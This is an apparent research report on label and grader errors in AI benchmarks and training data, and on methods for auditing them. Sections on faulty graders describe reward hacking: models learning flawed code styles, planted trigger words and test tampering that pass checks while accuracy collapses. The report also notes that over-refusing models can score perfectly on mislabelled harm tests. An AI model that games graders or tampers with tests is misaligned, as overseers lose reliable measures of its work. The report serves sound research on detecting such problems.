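Wrong answer keys are the simplest kind of label error. Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to 12 models from three companies. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), 63 of the 69 disputed questions had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 resolved cases. Correcting the 63 keys can change a model's score by at most about 1.2 percentage points, since they make up about 1.2% of the questions tested. Other wrong keys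 may remain, because a question would not be disputed if the models chose the same wrong answer as the key.

Correcting the label can't fix an ambiguous question, because the question has no single right answer. Rewriting the question changes the task, so models' answers to the old version no longer count. Repair therefore takes more work, and scores from before and after the rewrite aren't strictly comparable.

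Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a grader that marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong because the correct answer was "$5". Such a fault is likely to affect some models more than others, because each model tends to write amounts in its own way. A model that always adds the cents could lose credit on dozens of questions it answered correctly.

### How the corrections compare with those in trials

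As in the British cancer trial, the corrections changed only some of the results. FrontierMath's ranking stayed roughly the same even though its error rate was far higher than any in the trials, probably because most of its errors lowered all the models' scores.

The Stanford researchers, Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, found a clear exception in DeepSeek-R1, which ranked third from the bottom on the original version of a benchmark and second on the revised version. A jump that large suggests either that the models' scores were close together or that the benchmark's faults happened to penalise R1's style of answer. This is one striking example from a larger project, so it shows that a ranking can change a lot, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

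Correcting the labels changed models' absolute scores more than their rankings, and most of the decisions that changed depended on absolute scores. Epoch AI needed a true error rate to estimate what models couldn't solve. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified depended on whether a higher score still meant a better programmer. In the clinical trials, by contrast, the main decision was usually whether one treatment beat another.

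The range from 1% to 42% probably overstates the problem in a typical benchmark. Auditors tend to pick benchmarks that already look suspicious, and a finding that nearly every label was fine attracts little attention. Stanford HAI reports a lower figure, up to 5% with serious flaws, from a statistical search followed by AI screening and human review. Like the early FrontierMath estimate, though, that figure depends on how well the method detects errors.

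### When the score feeds a safety decision

OpenAI uses capability evaluations, which have included coding benchmarks, in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A test that rejects correct answers is therefore a safety problem, because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60% on the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. If the faulty problems were impossible to pass, no model could have triggered those safeguards, however capable.

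The error rates in FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU and the two coding benchmarks can't be carried over to labels for refusal, harmfulness or deception, because the benchmarks measure what a model can do and these labels measure how it behaves. A mathematician can show that an answer key is wrong, but labels for behavior rarely have an answer that an auditor can prove. For example, two careful people may disagree about whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, even if both apply the same policy sensibly.

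Deception labels are even harder to check, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model had some indication that it was false, and the transcript may not show this. If an auditor has only the transcript that the first grader read, even a very thorough review could report an error rate that is much too low. The auditor also needs independent evidence, such as the files the model had opened before it made the statement.

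A small share of wrong refusal labels could mislead a developer who cares about a model's absolute failure rate. Suppose that 5% of the requests in a test of harmful requests are harmless, perhaps because someone labelled every question about poisons as dangerous. Most of a good model's recorded failures could then be correct behaviour, while an overcautious model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. If the developer then trained the good model to lower its recorded failure rate, most of the examples would teach it to refuse harmless questions.

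## Errors in training labels and how models learn from them

Developers can correct a test score if they find a wrong label in the test, but they may have to retrain the model if they find a wrong training label after training. The harm from wrong training labels depends on how many there are and on whether the errors share a pattern that the model can learn.

### How noisy preference data is

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely given a trained model's predictions.

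| Dataset | Labelled by | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is a widely used Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Many of the flags behind the 39% rate are probably honest disagreement rather than mistakes. If people split 60 to 40 over a typical pair, 40% of votes go against the majority even when nobody makes a mistake.

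The method may also inflate the figure. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) list in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. Pan and colleagues therefore seem to have treated each answer separately, as chosen or rejected. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one would then be labelled "rejected", and a program could reasonably flag that label as an error.

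Another result suggests that the 39% aren't all random mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *RLTHF* that OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the human choice on 74.7% of HH-RLHF pairs. If people had flipped 39% of the labels at random, even a perfect judge would agree with only 61%. If both teams used the same human labels, most of the flagged ones must be close calls, artefacts of the flagging method, or errors that GPT-4o tends to make too.

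Estimates of label error that compare labels with a reference judgement, such as an expert's, are also high. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong by that standard, and report similar rates for AI judges. Experts disagree with one another too, so these figures also mix error with differences of opinion.

### From a biased preference to a biased model

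A reward model turns preferences into scores. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Fitting the model means finding scores that match how often each kind of answer wins.

Suppose 90% of people would choose answer A over answer B, so A's odds of winning are 9 to 1. If annotators accidentally flip 20% of their choices, A wins only 74% of the time, and its odds fall to about 2.8 to 1. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher. Two equally good answers still get equal scores. With enough labels, accidental flips narrow the gap between scores without changing which answer scores higher.

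Suppose 20% of the labels come from annotators who always pick the longer answer, and the rest come from annotators who judge carefully. When two answers are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time, and the reward model learns a bonus for length of about 0.4. If the longer answer is slightly worse, so that only 45% of careful annotators prefer it, it still wins 56% of the labels. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't remove the bonus.

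The next step can make this bias much stronger. Developers train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. If β is the weight of that penalty and training runs to its optimum, then

new odds of writing A rather than B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The length bonus multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 2.25 at β = 0.5 and by about 58 at β = 0.1. At the lower value, a 60-to-40 lean toward longer answers in the labels becomes a nearly fixed tendency in the model.

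Accidental flips have the opposite effect. At β = 0.5, correct labels would multiply the odds of the better answer by 81, but the labels with flips multiply them by only 8. A developer could offset the weaker signal by lowering β, but this would also strengthen any bonus for length.

### Experiments with wrong preferences

To study label noise, Gao and colleagues needed to know which answer in each pair was better, so they treated a large reward model's choices as correct. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, the reward model chose the better of each pair, and the researchers corrupted a set share of these choices. They trained the language model directly on the resulting preferences, without a separate reward model, and measured how often its answers beat those of its starting version.

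When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model worse.

This is roughly what random label flips would produce. If annotators flip a share e of the labels at random, a fraction 1 − 2e of the average signal remains. Raising the share of flipped labels from 0% to 10% therefore removes a fifth of the signal, and raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that remains.

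Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise, including one that made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and all three did similar harm. They concluded that the rate of noise matters more than the type. But none of the three made mistakes depend on a feature such as length, so the experiment doesn't show how a model responds to a consistent bias.

To test the value of correcting labels, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for every pair. They then substituted human labels on pairs where the reward model gave little or no support to GPT-4o's choice. Several rounds of this on HH-RLHF took only 6% of the human labels that full annotation would need, and raised the reward model's accuracy on new pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Using the same number of human labels on random HH-RLHF pairs raised accuracy only about a sixteenth as much. On a dataset of summaries,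 human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

A few corrections can't easily outweigh thousands of labels that repeat the same mistake. Besides relabelling, Xu and colleagues repeated each human label several times in the training data and left out many pairs with doubtful AI labels. In a separate test on HH-RLHF without these two steps, five rounds of relabelling brought accuracy to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

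The better labels also produced better language models. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on GPT-4o's labels beat its starting version 49.2% of the time, so the training had not improved it. The model trained entirely on human labels won 55.7% of the time, and the one trained with the targeted method won 58.1%. On the summaries, all the methods scored between 59% and 63%. Another AI model judged these comparisons, so the small differences deserve some caution, but correcting labels clearly mattered more here than it did for the main results of the clinical trials.

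### Random errors in pass or fail rewards

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do when a model learns from pass or fail verdicts. As in R1-Zero's training, each attempt gets a score relative to the other attempts at the same question. What matters is how far the right attempts outscore the wrong ones:

average score of right attempts − average score of wrong attempts = (1 − a − b) / σ

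Here a is the false acceptance rate, b is the false rejection rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. The numerator is the factor by which random errors shrink the gap between two models on a test. If half the attempts are right, the formula gives a gap of 2 for a perfect grader and 1.6 for a grader that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones.

As long as a + b is below 1, correct attempts become more common during training, and errors only slow the improvement. Above 1, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues saw this reversal when they used artificially corrupted verdicts to train a small model to write Python code.

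This analysis assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. An exploitable error violates that assumption because one kind of wrong answer passes much more often than the others.

### How a rare flawed style takes over

A model learning to write code might be graded by tests so strict that a correct solution passes only 60% of the time. Ordinary wrong answers never pass, but one flawed style passes 95% of the time. This style might be code that hides every failure and returns a plausible default value. Among the model's first 1,000 answers, 500 are correct, 499 are wrong in the ordinary way and one has the flawed style.

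In each round, the developer collects many answers, keeps those that pass, and trains the model to produce each kind of answer as often as it appears among those kept. This is simpler than R1-Zero's algorithm but, like it, favours whatever passes more often than average. Each round multiplies the odds of the flawed style against a correct solution by the ratio of their pass rates, 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.

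| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers in the flawed style | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 65.8% |
| 15 | 33.7% | 66.3% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 93.3% |

Accuracy peaks after the first round and then collapses, but the pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would think training was going well. If the flawed style had started out a thousand times rarer, it would have taken only about 15 more rounds to overtake correct solutions.

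An audit of the first answers would not have raised much concern. At that stage, the grader accepts only about 0.2% of the wrong answers and rejects 40% of the correct ones, so a + b is about 0.4, well below the danger point for random errors.

The false rejections give the flawed style its advantage. If correct solutions passed 99% of the time, training would favor them over the flawed style, even though the tests would still accept 95% of the flawed answers. Fixing tests that reject correct solutions can therefore protect against exploitation, as well as giving the model credit for those solutions.

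The flawed style can start out extremely rare, but it has to appear. Rad and colleagues show that training of this kind can't amplify an answer the model never produces. Among R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, a style with a one-in-a-million chance would have appeared about five times. The equations of Rad and colleagues also imply that a style that starts out rare grows more slowly than in the example. With R1-Zero's algorithm, a style that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common, and training may well end before it does.

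### Experiments that planted errors in the grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such takeovers in a controlled setting. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check, and deliberately built faults into the grader that gave the rewards.

Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. A grader that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models soon learned to avoid the format. Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the grader also accepted nearly right answers, the models learned to give those and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave.

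In the most striking test, the grader accepted any answer containing a particular word, which was "Certainly" in one version and "python" in another. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word before their normal working, and accuracy levelled off below its usual value. With "python", they began to write what looked like computer code followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The two faults were equally simple, but only the "python" fault encouraged a habit that interfered with the calculation.

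Egashira and colleagues also found that a grader with a lower initial error rate could do more harm. A grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer only hindered the model's learning, while a grader that accepted fewer wrong answers, but in a lopsided pattern, could make the model's accuracy collapse. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a grader will do.

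### Why other studies of wrong rewards disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and randomly inverted the verdicts for whole groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model scored within one point of the 89.0 it reached with no verdicts inverted, although at 20% the confidence interval extended to a loss of 2.9 points. At 40% and above, the score fell substantially.

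The researchers drew new errors each time, so a model could not exploit them. Inverting a share p of the groups multiplies each attempt's score by 1 − 2p on average, so at 20% noise the model still gets 60% of the usual push in the right direction.

Plesner and colleagues got a very different result when they replaced the tests with an AI judge that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model scored 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model's score peaked at 70.4, then fell to 65.2 while the judge's verdicts kept getting more favorable. Each judge was used in only one training run, so this isn't conclusive, but it looks very much like the worked example.

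Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, which reward the same wrong answer every time. They were responding to a 2025 study in which Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on supposedly wrong answers. It scored within 5% of a copy trained on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same number written in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16% of the data and trained the model again. On three sets of competition problems, the retrained model scored 8.5% to 10% lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop grew from 1.5% when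 a tenth of the training answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

These wrong answers came from the same model's earlier attempts, so the model could easily reproduce them. It earned much more reward from the wrong key than from the right one, and explored fewer alternatives. This systematic error is particularly harmful because the key rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. A developer who builds a training key from a model's own answers could create the same problem.

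Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. Across five large models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Few datasets have that many errors, so this result shows the effect of severe noise, not what a typical developer should expect.

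The earlier study also found that random rewards could raise Qwen's scores, which seems to contradict the arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces such gains to benchmark problems that Qwen models had memorised, and finds no such effect in Llama or OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen on newly generated sums that it could not have memorised, and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random or wrong rewards gave little or unstable improvement, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

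*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. The training algorithm limits the size of each update, and with random rewards this limit can make the model more confident in answers it already favours. On either account, the gains come from something the model had already learned, so they are poor evidence that wrong labels can teach it anything new.

### Real faults in a real set of tests

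Most of these experiments used artificial errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied the faults in tests that developers actually use. The tests come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with the original tests as reward and another with the extra tests, on the same 250 problems, and repeated the comparison five times.

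The original tests accepted many wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.4 points. Yet the model trained with those tests ended only 0.2 points behind on new problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Some of the rest may have been acceptable and failed only because the extra tests were faulty.

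So the grader was rewarding real mistakes, but they were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, and the untrained model already made them. Probably each wrong program passed only the few tests for its own problem, so there was no general trick to learn. Correct programs should have passed those tests too, so the wrong ones lacked the advantage that drives the worked example.

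Zhang's result is encouraging, but it covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. A larger model might find a trick that works across many problems. In the table, "persistent" means the same output gets the same wrong verdict every time.

| Study | Errors in the reward | Could the model learn to exploit them? | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random, drawn afresh each time | No | Small up to 20% noise |
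| Zhang | Persistent, different for each problem | Apparently not in 400 steps | Almost none |
| Zhu and Kang | Persistent wrong answer keys | Yes, when they matched the model's own mistakes | 8.5% to 10% lower with every key wrong |
| Egashira and colleagues | False acceptances tied to a word or a near miss | Yes | Stalled or collapsed |

The studies also differ in their models and tasks, but the type of error explains most of the disagreement. Wrong answer keys can do harm even when no single trick earns reward on every problem, because they withhold reward from the right answer. Zhang's faulty tests mostly gave extra reward to wrong programs and probably didn't reduce the reward for correct ones.

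### How few wrong labels can change a model broadly

The worked example and the "python" experiment suggest that there may be no safe share of exploitable errors. Very few of a grader's acceptances may be false at the start of training, but almost all of them can be false by the end, because training changes which answers the grader sees. A fixed set of preference labels carries less of this risk because the labels don't change as the model trains. But a reward model fitted to those labels keeps scoring new answers, and any bias it has learned applies to all of them.

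The damage may also extend beyond the task with the faulty labels. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found that a model that learns to cheat its grader can become misaligned more broadly. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in MBPP look like honest attempts. Rewarding code that tampers with the tests would plausibly teach a model to cheat, while rewarding an honest mistake may not. If so, one successful piece of tampering deserves more of an auditor's attention than many ordinary bugs.

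Correcting a faulty reward later may not undo everything the model learned from it. Zhang describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which the rate of cheating fell to 3% under a correct reward, but the model kept the ability to cheat.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that a model sometimes reaches the correct result through faulty reasoning. A grader that checks only the result then reinforces the faulty reasoning too. An audit that compares results with the answer key would find no error in such a label.

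### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Some researchers have tried to make training less sensitive to errors so that fewer labels need checking. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction term δ for each label to the reward model's formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + δ))

A penalty keeps δ at zero for most labels. When a label strongly contradicts the scores, a large δ can account for the mismatch, so the reward model doesn't have to change much to fit the label. This effectively caps the influence of any single label. The method improved a 7-billion-parameter model's dialogue and summaries, according to an AI judge.

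Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This guarantee doesn't cover a dataset in which 5% of the labels are wrong no matter how large it gets, though the method may still help there.

Pan and colleagues compare each label with those on similar answers and leave out a fixed share of the labels, choosing those that fit worst. Gao and colleagues had some success with a simpler filter that drops low-confidence labels, but it worked only for certain kinds of noise. Stronger general safeguards against overfitting did not help in their experiments.

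These methods look for labels that disagree with the rest, so they work best on scattered mistakes, which also do the least harm. Like the software that searches trial data for unusual hospitals, they can miss a fault that most labellers share, such as a preference for long answers.

Zhu and Kang tested five modified algorithms for training with pass or fail rewards, with half the answer keys wrong. None did consistently better than the standard algorithm, and all remained 3.1% to 7.3% behind training on correct keys. One of the five corrects for noise mathematically, but it failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rate. It assumes that errors occur at random, whereas a wrong key is wrong every time the question comes up.

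### Whether training concentrates mistakes where reviewers miss them

Unlike an illness in a clinical trial, a model trained on reviewers' approval adapts to what is recorded about it, so Bowkis and colleagues expect its remaining mistakes to be mostly ones that reviewers miss.

A rough calculation shows how this could make an audit underestimate the number of mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training removes 90% of the mistakes they notice and none of the others, which leaves 8 that they notice and 20 that they miss. Reviewers now catch 8 of 28 mistakes, or 29%. If they still assumed they were catching 80%, they would estimate that only 10 mistakes remained.

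Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that do safety research. They add several reasons why these systems' mistakes could be harder to find than people's. The systems may make errors that don't resemble human ones, and copies of the same model may repeat one another's errors. The systems can also produce more work than anyone has time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

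In the same calculation, the model makes far fewer mistakes after training (28 instead of 100), and no more hidden ones than before. A higher concentration of hidden mistakes makes an audit less reliable, but it doesn't by itself make the model worse. It would be more worrying if training added hidden mistakes because they earn more approval than honest work, as the flawed style does in the worked example. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that errors could become harder to spot over time, but they present this as a possibility, not a measured result.

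The experiments give some support to each side. When Egashira and colleagues' grader accepted near misses, the models soon made almost no mistakes that it would reject, so their errors were concentrated among those it accepted. By contrast, Zhang's wrong programs, which the untrained model had already produced, did not become more common. Training seems to concentrate errors most readily when they follow a simple pattern that works on many questions.

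Another reply is that human research has hidden errors too, and science usually corrects them. Physicists once widely believed in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, and abandoned it after new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but doubt that such correction will work for the alignment of very capable systems, because the experiment that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model. Their argument is strong for rare, irreversible failures but much weaker for everyday labels, since a developer who learns that a chatbot flatters its users can usually retrain it.

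Better reviewers should also help. The larger judge in Plesner and colleagues' experiment did much less damage than the smaller one. Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a difficult judgement into easier parts, but warn that some parts will still need judgement and that combining them is hard when their errors are related.

They also propose testing such remedies on tasks that an expert can judge reliably and a non-expert cannot. A developer could train a model on the non-experts' approval and have experts count the mistakes before and after training. If the non-experts caught a smaller share of the mistakes afterward, the argument would have direct evidence from human reviewers as well as from faulty programs.

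## Choosing which labels to check

Some wrong labels do almost no harm and others can spoil a training run, so a developer who can't check every label has to choose carefully which ones to check. The developer can base the audit on the triggers and central monitoring used in clinical trials. A program computes risk signals for each label, such as how many other labellers disagreed with it, and uses them to rank the labels. An auditor then works down the list and decides which labels are wrong.

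### Ranking by chance and harm

A sensible ranking multiplies two numbers:

priority = chance that the label is wrong × harm if the error stands

The figures below are invented for illustration, with harm on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Label | Chance of error | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between two good poems | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Answer key for one question in a large maths test | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
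| Pass mark for code that changed a test file | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| "Harmless" verdict in a test with a strict limit | 3% | 50 | 1.5 |

The choice of which labels to check depends on the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. Going by likelihood alone, a developer would check the poems first and the "harmless" verdict last. But a wrong preference between two good poems hardly matters, and an auditor probably couldn't determine which was better anyway. Code that changed a test file usually did so for a good reason, but if it passed by tampering, rewarding it may teach the model to cheat more widely.

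None of the usual signals measures the harm a wrong label could do, so the developer has to estimate it from what the label will be used for and how far a mistake could spread. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced some wrong answer keys to older benchmarks that later ones had copied. In one problem, a hawk drops its prey from 180 metres, and the prey travels 209.1 metres along its curved path. A multiple-choice version gave 198.7 metres as the correct answer, and another benchmark copied the mistake. An error in a widely copied source deserves more attention than the same error in a single test.

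*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that comes close to ranking suspected benchmark faults by probability and harm. A language model reviews a benchmark task and gives each suspected fault a severity level and a probability of being real. However, the tool hides every finding with a probability below 0.3, so it would hide a critical fault with a 25% chance of being real but show a trivial one with a 90% chance. Ranking findings by severity multiplied by probability would avoid this, provided the model's probabilities were roughly right.

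### Odd response patterns across many models

Better models are normally more likely to get a question right. If the answer key is wrong, they may match it less often than weaker models do.

Land and Bikel used this pattern to search seven benchmarks with about 21,000 items, using the answers of 114 models. Four of the benchmarks test reward models and AI judges, so their keys are preferences between answers. The other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of questions together:

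P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d.

Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally. They then fitted the curve to every item twice, once with d fixed at 1, as it should be for a sound key, and once with d fixed at 0. They listed the items that the second curve fitted better, ranked from the largest difference to the smallest.

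Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the top 200 items had a wrong label. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgements after reading arguments from models on both sides. When Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a label correct when the choice was a matter of taste.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differed from the key is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Both methods need a good range of models. The more elaborate method's precision in its top 100 items was 98% with 114 models, but only 71% with seven.

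Many errors came from the rules used to build the benchmarks. RM-Bench, for example, pairs a short correct answer with a longer answer that contains a planted mistake, to test whether reward models favour length. In some pairs, the short answer was too short to be useful. For one programming request, the preferred answer only restated the request in a sentence, while the rejected answer contained working code. An auditor who finds an error like this should examine the rule that produced it before moving on to the next item.

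Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used simpler statistics based on correlations between questions. If a total score fairly summarizes a model's ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right, so a question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspicious. Expert reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share they found faulty in any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of the 50.

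Some of these faults would be hard to see from the answer key alone. For example, one safety benchmark asked models for a story about a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) to see whether they would write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored better.

The cause of a suspicious pattern can't be determined from the pattern alone, so *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) presents a similar ranking as a first filter for human reviewers. Sometimes the flagged item has no fault. Six items from GPQA, a difficult science test written by experts, appeared on Land and Bikel's list, apparently because strong models agreed on a tempting wrong answer while weak ones guessed. However, Land and Bikel had assumed that GPQA's answer keys were correct, so a few of the six may be real errors.

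### Influence between similar labels

Response patterns suit benchmarks, which many models have already answered, but training labels usually have no such record. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) instead looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. Their method simplifies the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a team's result among its members according to what each adds to every possible subgroup. Computing it exactly for a large dataset is impractical, so they measured only what each example adds on its own.

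The researchers applied the method to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. For each record, a program finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. A language model then estimates how likely the recorded choice is, first with no example and then with each similar record as an example. If the examples make the recorded choice much less likely, the label may conflict with the labels on similar records. A label is also suspicious if the examples make the choice much more likely, because the choice often looked very implausible without them.

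In one case the method flagged, a user who had been drinking asked whether it was safe to drive. The human labeller preferred an answer that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that recommended a bus or taxi.

Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 records in the test set and had an AI arbitrator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, examine them. It judged 31.5% of the flagged records faulty, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. In the much larger training set, the figures were 32.4% and 14.9%. An auditor who checked the flagged records would therefore find roughly twice as many errors per check as one choosing at random, although most of the flagged labels were acceptable.

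The signal did better on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated single answers. Among answers with the top rating, Song and colleagues looked for ones that made the model worse at predicting other top-rated answers, then compared them with similar answers that had received low ratings. The arbitrator found inconsistent ratings in 18 of 70 such comparisons, against 4 of 70 in a random control group. In one example, two answers contained invented research for a student's project, but one received the highest rating and the other a low one.

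Repairing the flagged training labels helped a little. A model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels agreed with the corrected test labels 69.2% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one trained on repaired labels. Another run with repaired labels reached 69.5%, so the overall gain is uncertain. The benefit was clearer on the 142 test records whose labels the arbitrator had reversed, where accuracy averaged 71.9% with repaired training labels and 68.3% without, over five runs each.

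Deleting the flagged training records without consulting the arbitrator gave almost the same overall accuracy, 69.7%, even though the arbitrator would have cleared more than half of them. A developer with plenty of training data may therefore be able to delete flagged records without an auditor. Deleting flagged items from an evaluation is riskier, because it changes what the test measures.

Unusual records also need some protection. A prompt can look inconsistent simply because nothing else in the dataset resembles it, so Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated prompts from deletion. Without this exemption, an audit could gradually remove the rare cases that matter most in a safety dataset.

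### AI agents that inspect tasks

An AI agent can also read a task and look for faults directly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects the task's instructions, reference answer, tests and other files into a standard form. Another inspects them and reports each fault with a severity score, the file that supports the finding and a suggested repair.

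The agents reported a major fault in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where about half of the issues concerned the evaluation itself, including unreliable AI judges. These faults are only suspected. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. Those 56 findings came from only 12 benchmarks, so the safety figure in particular needs more checking.

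The agents found more faults when they could also read recordings of models attempting the tasks. On average, inspecting the files alone revealed only 53% of the major faults found with recordings. For example, a mismatch between the instructions and the software may become obvious only when a model tries to follow the instructions.

In one test, Wang and colleagues compared the agents' findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of computer tasks, had proposed independently. The agents had found 14 of 21 issues and partly identified another three. This is encouraging, although the maintainers' list was incomplete.

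*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes another system for Terminal-Bench, in which a separate agent verifies the audit report and the maintainers review proposed repairs. The system also requires a known correct solution to pass the tests reliably. This is an easy way to find false rejections, which can give a flawed style its advantage during training.

### Disagreement and statistics for each labeller

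If several people label the same items, an auditor can look for mistakes where their labels differ. Suppose two people each label 1,000 answers as good or bad, and each makes 100 mistakes, independently of the other. They will disagree on about 180 answers. One of them must be wrong each time, so an auditor who checks only those answers can find about 180 of the 200 mistakes. The other 20 are on the 10 or so answers that both people got wrong.

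Disagreement can also help choose which answer keys to check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, used disagreements to select keys, then checked them with the help of a search tool. For factual questions, a search can supply evidence that another opinion would not.

Comparing statistics across labellers is closer to the central monitoring of trial sites. Suppose a labeller marks 20% of 400 answers as harmful, while colleagues mark 10% of similar answers. Chance would normally move a labeller's rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is worth investigating. But the labeller may have received harder answers, just as one trial centre looked suspicious because its patients were older and sicker. Assigning answers to labellers at random makes the comparison fairer.

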